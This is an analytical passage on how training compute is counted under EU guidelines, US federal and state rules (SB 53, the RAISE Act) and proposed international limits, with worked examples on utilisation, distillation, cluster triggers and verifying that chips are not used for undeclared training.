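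| Figure used as utilisation | Value | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Average MFU, surviving work only | 36.9% | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Average MFU, including lost work | 38.4% | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| MFU while training is under way | 41% | Just over 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Value assumed in the Commission's examples | 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Chip counters, if every forward pass is repeated | 51% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
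| Busy share | 94% | 2.3 × 10^25 |

Only the first two values keep the model below the threshold. The 41% is measured correctly, but applying it to all 70 days counts the pauses as training time. The 50% is an assumption from the Commission's worked examples and isn't an official default, but a developer without good records might copy it. Using either of the last two values would be a mistake, because recomputation doesn't count and a busy chip rarely runs at peak speed.

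The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would be within the margin even if the true total were 1.17 × 10^25. The developer must use its best judgement and document its assumptions, so it can't simply pick the lowest number in the range. Two honest developers could still report totals for the same run that fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

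In a study for the Joint Research Centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position, Erben and colleagues proposed a stricter procedure. Developers would have to report both estimates, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) would determine whether the model exceeds the threshold. With the architecture-based estimate of 9.0 × 10^24 and the hardware-based estimate of 1.2 × 10^25, the mean is about 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the developer used the correct average MFU, the mean would be 9.0 × 10^24. Averaging halves the effect of a poor utilisation figure on a logarithmic scale. A large gap between the estimates would also prompt a regulator to look for the cause, which may be the greater benefit.

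They also suggested that developers could skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of the compute. This would save developers some work but add another uncertainty near the threshold. If a developer tracked 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and that were only 80% of the total, the full figure would be about 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### Rollouts and lost work

The European Commission doesn't mention rollouts in its counting rules, but they fit its description of synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, because a model generates them and the developer trains on them. If rollouts are counted as such data, the discarded ones count too, and in a test by Gao and colleagues these sometimes far outnumbered the ones kept.

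Suppose the developer in the example adds a stage of reinforcement learning. The model generates 4 trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. Generation takes two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six.

| What the developer counts | Reinforcement learning | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 6 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Updates and the rollouts it trains on | 8 × 10^23 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
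| Updates and all rollouts | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |

Counting the discarded rollouts pushes the model over the threshold. Because the Commission wants an estimate before pretraining starts, the developer would have to predict months ahead how many rollouts it will discard. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the reward model, but doesn't mention the compute used to run it on 4 trillion tokens.

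Erben and colleagues offer a test for methods that the rules don't name. They would include a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts count because they depend on the current state. The compute used to generate a fixed dataset with a model doesn't count if a developer could reuse the dataset for other models. The Commission's rule is broader because it counts this compute unless the dataset is public.

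The Commission doesn't mention lost work either. A failure erases the parameter updates made since the last checkpoint, so the operations that produced them contribute nothing to the finished model. The general rule therefore suggests leaving those operations out. The architecture-based approach normally does so already. The hardware-based approach counts them, which adds 4% to the total in the example, so the developer has to subtract them.

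The same reasoning probably excludes discarded branches, which are versions of a model that a developer trains for a while and then abandons. A branch counts if the developer merges it into the final model. Idle time affects the result only through the utilisation figure, because idle chips perform no training operations.

### Modifying another developer's model

A company that modifies another developer's model may become legally responsible for the result as a provider. The European Commission considers the company a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

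If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is a third of Meta's published training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama and stay below the limit, although a new model trained with the same amount would exceed the main threshold. If Meta had not disclosed its training compute and the company could not estimate it, the limit would be a quarter as high.

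The Commission argues that the limit should be relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". If a company exceeds the limit when modifying a model that already has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too.

The Commission treats everything the original developer does to its own model from the start of the main pretraining run, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The one-third rule therefore does not apply to that developer.

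### Three standards compared

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published its issue brief on measuring training compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) knew of only one other public set of guidelines, the Commission's draft, and argued that both left loopholes.

The table shows whether each standard counts an activity. "Unstated" means the text doesn't name the activity, and any answer that follows is inferred from the text's general rule. The Forum's column relies partly on the description by Casper and colleagues, and a dash means this description doesn't make clear whether the activity counts.

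| Activity | European Commission, final text | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | No | No | Yes |
| Lost work | Unstated, probably no | – | Unstated, probably yes |
| Discarded branches | Unstated, probably no unless merged | No | Yes |
| Failed experiments | No | – | Unstated, a grey area |
| Synthetic data | Yes, unless publicly accessible | Apparently no | Yes, unless already openly available |
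| Training of teacher models | No | No | Yes, unless already openly available |
| Rollouts | Unstated, probably yes | – | Unstated, probably yes |
| Idle time | Unstated, no operations to count | – | Unstated, no operations to count |

The Forum's "apparently no" for synthetic data is also an inference. Casper and colleagues credit the Commission, but not the Forum, with supporting the inclusion of data curation. They also praise the Commission for counting teacher models, as its draft did. The final text leaves out the training of teacher models, which brings it closer to the Forum's position.

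### The distillation loophole

Distillation can transfer much of a large "teacher" model's ability to a small "student" model. In an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. A rule that counts only the student's training leaves out most of the compute that went into producing the student.

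Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion parameters was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher generates 10 trillion tokens of private text, and the developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on that text.

| What the developer counts | Total for the student |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| The same, plus generating the text (the Commission's rule) | 5.8 × 10^24 |
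| The same, plus training the teacher (the rule proposed by Casper and colleagues) | 5.4 × 10^25 |

Under the Commission's rule, the student stays well below 10^25 FLOP, while under the broader rule it exceeds the threshold more than fivefold. The teacher is also above the threshold, so its developer has duties if it places the teacher on the EU market. The developer may avoid these duties by keeping the teacher in-house. However, the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't explain whether distillation is such a process.

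*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary in Technology's Legal Edge, takes the stricter view that the original model's compute also counts for a distilled variant, and that a small variant of a general-purpose model is therefore general-purpose too. This fits the Commission's broad idea of a model's lifecycle, but it is hard to reconcile with the annex on counting, which excludes the training of a parent model even if the law treats the parent and the distilled model as the same model.

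### Seven principles for a broader count

Casper and colleagues want developers to count the resources they actually spend, including those that a simple description of the final training run would leave out. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all technical costs and compute spent on the way to the final system.
2. Exclude open resources that already existed.
3. Exclude activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society.
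4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised accounting reports that others can audit.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The exclusion for open resources could let a developer leave a half-finished model's training out of the count by publishing the model first. To close this loophole, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months. A similar condition could fix the Commission's exception for public synthetic data.

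The safety exclusion is meant to avoid penalising developers for taking precautions. It would cover training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission counts this training because it updates the model's parameters. But training often makes a model both safer and more useful, and developers have an incentive to label capability work as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require a detailed justification for each exemption.

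These justifications would go into the itemised report. For each data preparation, training or testing activity, the developer would state its purpose, any open resources or estimates used, and how the developer calculated the cost and compute. An auditor could then see, for instance, that a developer had left out a teacher model, and check why. The Commission's basic notification requires only the total and the estimation method, although the Commission can request more.

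The separate cost threshold covers spending that a count of operations doesn't measure, such as spending on human-written data, which is expensive but takes no compute. Machine-generated data can be cheap but take a lot of compute, so a developer could shift between the two to stay below a single threshold. Cost records can also help when a developer buys answers from another company's model and doesn't know how many operations they required.

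### What a broader count would cost

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that strict accounting could burden developers and create security risks if regulators receive sensitive information. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, but a leaked itemised report could still harm a developer by showing competitors how it divides its compute between pretraining, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

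Shared research is harder to count because a single experiment can improve several later models. Even at 10% of their 16-bit peak, the roughly 900,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI's research and development would perform 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. Assigning 1% of this to a small model would put it at nearly three times the 10^25 threshold or more. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable and rely on itemised reports to show how developers handle it, but regulators would still need a rule for dividing shared work.

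A narrow count is easier to apply and tracks the final model more closely. If two developers train identical models and one loses a fifth of its work to failures, counting the lost work would give that developer's model a higher total even though both models are equally capable. Erben and colleagues raise a similar concern about merging two models. Their compute adds up, but their capabilities don't increase in proportion, so a strict rule could discourage a useful technique.

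Leaving out recomputation and lost work therefore seems reasonable for a threshold meant to indicate capability. The case for counting a teacher model's compute is stronger, because the teacher's training directly affects what the student can learn. But counting all of it for every student would overstate the capabilities of weak students, which don't acquire all of their teacher's abilities. A regulator could instead require developers to report the teacher's compute separately, and examine the student's capabilities when the teacher's compute exceeds the threshold.

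### Reasoning training and inference scaling

Even a complete count would treat all operations as equally useful. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers have since put more compute into reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to work through problems before answering.

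Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a later reasoning model. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The additional training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This comparison assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which isn't certain. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 use more compute on each answer.

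DeepSeek's figures provide firmer evidence. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. If a different company had applied the same reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's base model, it would also have stayed below the one-third limit for modifications, despite the large change in capability. The limit is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the company had become a provider.

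Reasoning models also use more compute when answering users, which the EU's threshold doesn't count. Erben and colleagues list this as a challenge for thresholds, because the extra compute improves a model's answers without changing its training compute. At its early 2025 rate, DeepSeek's service would have taken just over 100 days to perform as many operations for its users as pretraining V3 had required. The threshold also doesn't account for tools such as web search and code execution, which Epoch AI identifies as another source of capability.

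The boundary between training and inference is blurring. Erben and colleagues cite self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, and synthetic data, both of which use inference during training. They warn that any fixed definition of cumulative compute will encourage methods that satisfy its wording but avoid its purpose, and will need frequent reassessment.

They nevertheless recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the threshold twice a year. At 10^26, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, but regulators can examine only a limited number of models, which is a reason to raise it.

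Epoch AI also expects compute thresholds to remain useful, partly because the most capable models will probably still be among those that use the most compute. The essay recommends combining thresholds with capability tests, or regulating particular applications or whole companies instead of single models. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP based on its capabilities or impact, but it would have to identify such models itself, because their developers don't have to notify it.

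## United States rules: counting operations or counting capacity

The European Union's threshold depends on the operations that go into a model, so idle chips don't count toward it. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required reports on very large models and, separately, on very large clusters, even if their chips were idle. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California has since passed a law that counts only operations.

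*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares the compute used for a task to the distance a car has travelled. In those terms, the order's cluster trigger was based on the car's top speed, since it depended on a cluster's capacity regardless of whether anyone used it.

### Two triggers in one order

The order told the Commerce Department to set the technical limits and supplied provisional ones. Under these (Federal Register, 2023), a developer had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A cluster's owner had to report it if its machines shared a single data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and the cluster had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations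 a second for training AI.

Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished model, who held the model's parameters, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it misbehave. Cluster owners had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, but not how busy the chips were or what the chips were used for.

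A cluster exactly at the capacity limit would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at peak speed, or 29 days at an MFU of 40%. But large training runs usually last two to four months, so a much smaller cluster is enough. Over 90 days at the same MFU, about 32,500 H100s reach 10^26, and their combined peak is a third of the capacity limit. A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model without having to report the cluster.

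Another part of the order combined the two limits. It told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained large models. Until the department decided otherwise, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the capacity limit. A foreign customer that trained a model on 32,500 H100s for 90 days would have met the first condition but not the second.

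### How many chips make 10^20 operations a second

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, so about 101,000 of them reach 10^20 operations a second. But the order did not specify a number precision, and the same chip is twice as fast at 8 bits. Nvidia's chips can also skip some of the zeros in a matrix, a feature called sparsity, which doubles the theoretical peak again. The table gives the number of chips that reach the limit under each reading. It uses Epoch AI's figure of 2.53 H100e for a GB200 and assumes that the GB200 gains as much from lower precision and sparsity as the H100 does.

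| Peak speed used | H100s | GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 25,000 | 10,000 |

If the invented fleet's 90,000 installed H100s were all in one data centre, they would fall 11% short of the limit using 16-bit arithmetic and exceed it by 78% using 8-bit arithmetic. The words "for training AI" might have excluded number formats used only for inference, but they would not have settled which format to count, because DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic.

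None of these figures depends on utilisation. A cluster of 101,000 H100s met the trigger whether it ran at an MFU of 40%, ran at the 11% reported for xAI, or had never run a job.

The networking condition limited the trigger to clusters that could work on one model, since slow connections would delay every step of a large training run. The order's phrase "transitively connected" means that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct link. An owner could have avoided the trigger by joining two halves of a cluster through a link slower than 100 gigabits a second, or by putting them in separate data centres. Training across both halves would then have been slower, a problem SpaceX reportedly had when it tried to connect its Memphis campuses.

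A fixed capacity limit also covers smaller sites as chips improve. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip, a cluster at the 16-bit limit needs about 147 megawatts of IT power with H100s and 84 megawatts with GB200s.

### The Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). American companies would email the bureau every quarter if they had carried out, or planned to carry out within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations, or if they had, or planned to have within six months, a cluster above 10^20 operations a second. The bureau would reply with questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer.

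The six-month horizon would usually have given the bureau early warning. A notice due on 15 April had to list everything planned until 15 October, so the bureau would have learned in April about a run planned for July. But it could still have learned of a hastily planned run only after the run ended. If a developer decided on 20 April to start a 29-day run on 1 May, its next notice would have been due on 15 July, more than six weeks after the run ended.

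The proposal changed the definition of a cluster by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second, excluding sparsity and dropping the requirement that the machines share a single data centre. Two sites with a fast enough connection might therefore have counted as one cluster. The proposal still did not specify a number precision, so the twofold difference between 16 and 8 bits remained.

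The proposal was clearer about how to count operations. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the convention behind the factor of six in the short formula for training compute. It defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the limit applied to a training run, and the proposal did not explain whether several runs on the same model added up. If a developer trained one model in three bursts of 4 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, but no single burst would exceed the limit.

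The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It said that all or virtually all models then in use were below the model limit.

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) argued that this modest paperwork mattered because companies would face penalties for withholding information. Until then, much of what AI companies told the government had been voluntary. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President collect information about industries important to national defence. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected to using an emergency law for this purpose in peacetime. Bullock thought this was a reasonable policy objection but a weak legal one, because the law defines national defence very broadly.

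The companies most likely to be covered did not oppose mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report every six months instead of every three and to have more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted the bureau to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security.

Bullock expected some version of the rule to take effect unless the next administration changed course. That administration revoked the order that had called for the rule. In February 2026, a tracker of federal rules still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal with no final version.

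The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set another federal threshold. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that it restricted exports of chips and, for the first time, exports of the parameters of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, by the law firm Akin, reports that the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce the rule.

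The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not appear to commit them to reporting operations or chips. The Associated Press and Forbes describe commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could still ask for records of operations or chips.

### California's cumulative count

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Repeated training bursts on one model therefore add up, and the three bursts of 4 × 10^25 operations would take it over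 the threshold.

Versions that branch off from the same base model probably need separate totals. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, then 1 × 10^25 to turn it into a coding model and, separately, 3 × 10^25 to turn it into a reasoning model. The coding model's total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the limit, and the reasoning model's is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. All the work together comes to 1.2 × 10^26, but no single model received that much.

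The law applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer can therefore come under the law when it starts a large enough run, before the count passes 10^26.

Revenue determines which developers have the heavier duties. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, puts the threshold for a "large frontier developer" at $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up with few customers could spend about $280 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations (at $2 per H100-hour and an MFU of 40%) and still fall below that threshold.

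Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of its models. The law also requires public transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. It does not require developers to report their compute total regularly, and each developer has to work out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations.

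### Cost tests and the New York law

California's legislature had tried a different design a year earlier with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill's threshold was at first 10^26 operations alone, but the final version also required the compute to cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

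A cost test depends on rental prices and on how efficiently the developer uses its chips. At an MFU of 40%, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour but only $98 million at $1.40. At the lower price, the bill would not have covered the run. An inefficient developer would have been more likely to stay covered, because it also pays for the time its chips are idle.

New York's legislature used a similar test in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, which would have narrowed the distillation loophole in the EU's count. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer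 to California's law, so developers can no longer rely on the June wording to determine what they must count. According to WXXI News and Mondaq, developers have to register from November 2026 and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What passes 10^26 operations | Later training of the same model | Money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | A model | Not specified | None |
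| Commerce proposal, never final | A training run | Counts as training, but adding up runs is unclear | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed | A model | Separate limit for fine-tuning | Compute cost |
| SB 53, enacted | A model | Added to the original run | Revenue, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | A model | Separate limit for distilled models | Compute cost |

The same choices matter in New York's final text and in Illinois' SB 315. A developer near 10^26 operations needs to know whether later training counts toward the total. To enforce the threshold, a state needs someone other than the developer to check the count.

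### One developer under five rules

Suppose a developer with annual revenue above $500 million has three groups of H100s. At one site, 60,000 chips train a single model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which takes about 98 days at an MFU of 40%. Four other sites, with 20,000 chips each, train 30 unrelated models with 2 × 10^25 operations apiece. A sixth site has 150,000 chips on a fast network and only serves users. The table applies the order and the Commerce proposal as if both were in effect, and assumes that "for training AI" includes any cluster that could train a model.

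| Rule | One large run | 30 smaller runs | Inference fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order's and proposal's model trigger | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The order's and proposal's cluster trigger, 16-bit | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| The same trigger, 8-bit | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The EU's 10^25 threshold | Covered | Each model covered, if on the EU market | Not covered |

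The 30 smaller runs total 6 × 10^26 operations, three times as many as the large run, but no American rule in the table covers them. If the developer instead applied six of those runs to one model, the sixth would push it past California's limit.

The inference fleet also does computing for users that no operation count includes. If it ran at 21% of its 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's nodes did, it would perform 2 × 10^26 of these operations in about 74 days.

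Under the cluster trigger, a government would learn that the sixth site exists and that the developer could use it to repeat the large run in about 39 days at an MFU of 40%, but not whether the developer intended to. If the developer rented the site, the owner would have to report it, and the government would have to ask who the tenant was. The order did not specify whether a tenant with exclusive use also "possessed" the cluster.

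### What a capacity trigger can and cannot do

Capacity is easier to check than training compute. An inspector can count the chips and look up their peak speed without knowing a model's design or guessing how heavily the chips were used. Companies also have to order chips and connect buildings to the grid long before a large run starts, so a government has time to prepare.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds based on training compute and mention the cluster trigger only in a footnote. They treat it separately because it concerns "the mere possession of computing infrastructure" that can also serve users. Their main argument, that training compute is linked to a model's capabilities, doesn't apply to an idle cluster. Some of the practical advantages still apply, since outsiders can verify a cluster's capacity, governments can measure it early, and only well-funded companies reach a high limit.

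A capacity trigger also covers companies that train nothing large, such as one that uses its chips to choose advertisements. Whether this is a serious drawback depends on the duties that follow. A brief notice of a cluster's location and size would fit Heim and Koessler's idea of a first filter, and would be little burden to an advertising company that was covered unnecessarily. A duty to test models for dangerous capabilities would make no sense for a cluster that has never trained one.

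Training spread over several sites is a more serious problem, because each cluster can stay below the limit while the developer uses all of them to train one very large model. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper by the AI developer Cohere that is sceptical of compute thresholds, raises a related problem for operation counts. If several parties train a model together on their own hardware, the total is hard to measure. A single developer with several sites should at least have the records to add up its own operations, so the operation count works better in that case.

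Cohere also expects that developers will deliberately limit training compute and improve their models in other ways, such as having a model generate several answers and choose the best. Heim and Koessler respond to the general worry about evasion by arguing that a developer that trains with less compute will usually get a less capable, and so less risky, model. That argument is weaker when the developer uses the saved compute to answer users. A capacity trigger avoids this problem because it covers chips regardless of how they are used.

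But Cohere's main objection to compute thresholds applies even more to capacity. Cohere argues that risk depends on a model's data, its safety training and where people use it. A regulator can learn even less about these factors from a cluster's peak speed than from a model's training compute. Cohere compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by wattage, when the same wattage might power a refrigerator or run through a dangling live wire.

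Some of Cohere's evidence is less persuasive. Cohere points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with over 20 times as many parameters. This compares the models' sizes, and a small model can still take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough data. Cohere's proposal to base thresholds on the top scores in regularly updated tests would track capability more directly, but a developer can't run those tests before it has trained the model.

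Heim and Koessler and the California legislature disagree about whether to count training after pretraining. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because many different companies fine-tune the same model, although they cite estimates that later improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They also thought the exact counting method was not critical while the compute used for the largest runs grew fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% difference between two methods amounts to just over two months of growth. That matters little when setting a threshold for the whole industry, but it could push a company's model from 10% below the threshold to above it. California's cumulative count suits current training better, given the growth of reinforcement learning.

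The two triggers would work best together, with a light duty to register large clusters and heavier duties for the models. The register would also help regulators check a developer's count. Suppose the developer in the example claimed that its 98-day run on 60,000 H100s had used only 8 × 10^25 operations, below California's limit. A regulator could use the registered cluster size to calculate that this implies an MFU of 16%, and could then ask for the training logs. California has no such register, so it would have to get the cluster's size from the developer or its cloud company.

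## Proposed international limits: proving what every chip was doing

A regulator that knows the size of a developer's clusters can judge whether the developer's declared compute is plausible. An international agreement to limit training would need stronger evidence. Each government would want to be sure that its rivals weren't training a forbidden model on chips they had declared idle or busy serving users, since a chip can switch from either state to training within minutes.

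Inspectors would therefore have to account for all the chip time in a fleet:

installed chip-hours = training + inference + idle time and repairs + unexplained time

The unexplained part has to be too small for a forbidden training run. How small that is depends on the agreement's limit.

### The limits in four proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying such agreements. Four, all from 2025, set numerical limits: a draft treaty against superintelligence by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

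| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on speeds above | Licence or monitoring of capacity above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

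Scher and colleagues would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, however much compute it takes.

The highest ban threshold is 1,000 times the lowest. The lowest would have prohibited DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain, while the highest is 26 times the published training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The speed limits range from 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100 to 100,000 H100s running at their 16-bit peak. Aguirre wants caps on both training and running AI systems, because he worries about systems that work too fast as well as ones that are too capable. Under his proposal, inspectors would have to examine inference even if they were sure it concealed no training.

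A low compute limit requires inspectors to account for chip time very precisely. A fleet of 1 million H100s has 720 million chip-hours in 30 days, enough for 9 × 10^26 FLOP at an MFU of 35%. An undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would take up 11% of those hours, a run of 10^25 about 1.1%, and a run of 10^24 0.11%. To rule out the smallest of these runs, inspectors would have to account for all but about a thousandth of the month's chip time.

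### Training in the gaps between users

Chips that wait for users are a large item in this account. Suppose 1 million H100s serve users and 18% of them are spare on average, the share of peak capacity that DeepSeek could release over a day. If those 180,000 chips trained a model at an MFU of 35%, they would perform:

180,000 × 86,400 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day

At that rate they would pass 10^25 FLOP in less than two days, 10^26 in less than 19 days and 10^27 in about six months.

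A real operator would get much less. The 18% is a daily average, and there is no spare capacity at the busiest hour. A training run would therefore have to stop every day and restart from a checkpoint. Other idle periods last only seconds and affect different chips at different times, but a large training run needs thousands of chips working in step.

Memory is another obstacle. A serving chip already holds the model for users and the intermediate results of their unfinished answers. Training needs room for a second model, along with the pending update and running averages for each of its parameters. The update and averages can take several times as much memory as the parameters. The network may also be too slow for a training run on 180,000 chips, because a serving cluster needs fast links only within each group of chips that shares a model, such as DeepSeek's groups of 144.

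The operator also needs some of the spare chips as a reserve for failures and sudden demand.

Even so, a tenth of the calculated amount would reach 10^25 FLOP in 19 days. Reinforcement learning also suits such gaps better than pretraining does, because serving chips can generate rollouts between user requests, as they did in tests of ROSE. If the 180,000 chips ran at 14% of peak speed, as DeepSeek's decoding nodes did, they would use about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP a day to generate rollouts.

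Rollouts are inference done for training, so it is hard to write a rule that limits training but permits inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between the two may stop being a reliable boundary. An inspector who confirmed that a chip only generated text would still have to find out whether the text went to a user or into a training run.

### A declared amount and an undeclared run

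In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish verifying the compute that a developer declares for a model from verifying that the developer has no undeclared training runs.

For a declared model, a regulator can compare the two usual compute estimates with a third based on energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report. Estimates made honestly can differ by a factor of two, so a small gap is only weak evidence. A developer could also invent figures that agree with each other.

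Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, because they already record customers' usage for billing and performance monitoring. But their records mostly give an upper limit on the size of a run, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate.

A regulator could use scaling laws to estimate a model's pretraining compute from its test results. This reveals no trade secrets, but it only works for models that the regulator knows about and can test.

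Verifying declared training runs cannot rule out undeclared ones. If a developer with 1 million chips declares one 70-day run on 4,096 of them, inspectors could confirm every operation in that run and still not know what the other 99.6% of the chips were doing.

Erben and colleagues suggest two ways to find undeclared runs. Cloud companies would identify their largest customers, and regulators would keep a map of large clusters. These measures show who could have trained a large model. To find out whether anyone did, inspectors would need usage records for every chip on the map, including supposedly idle ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this task into accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure that no hidden ones exist.

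### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors would first need an inventory of chips, because they can't account for the time of a chip they don't know about. New chips are relatively easy to follow. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it until an operator installs it in a monitored data centre.

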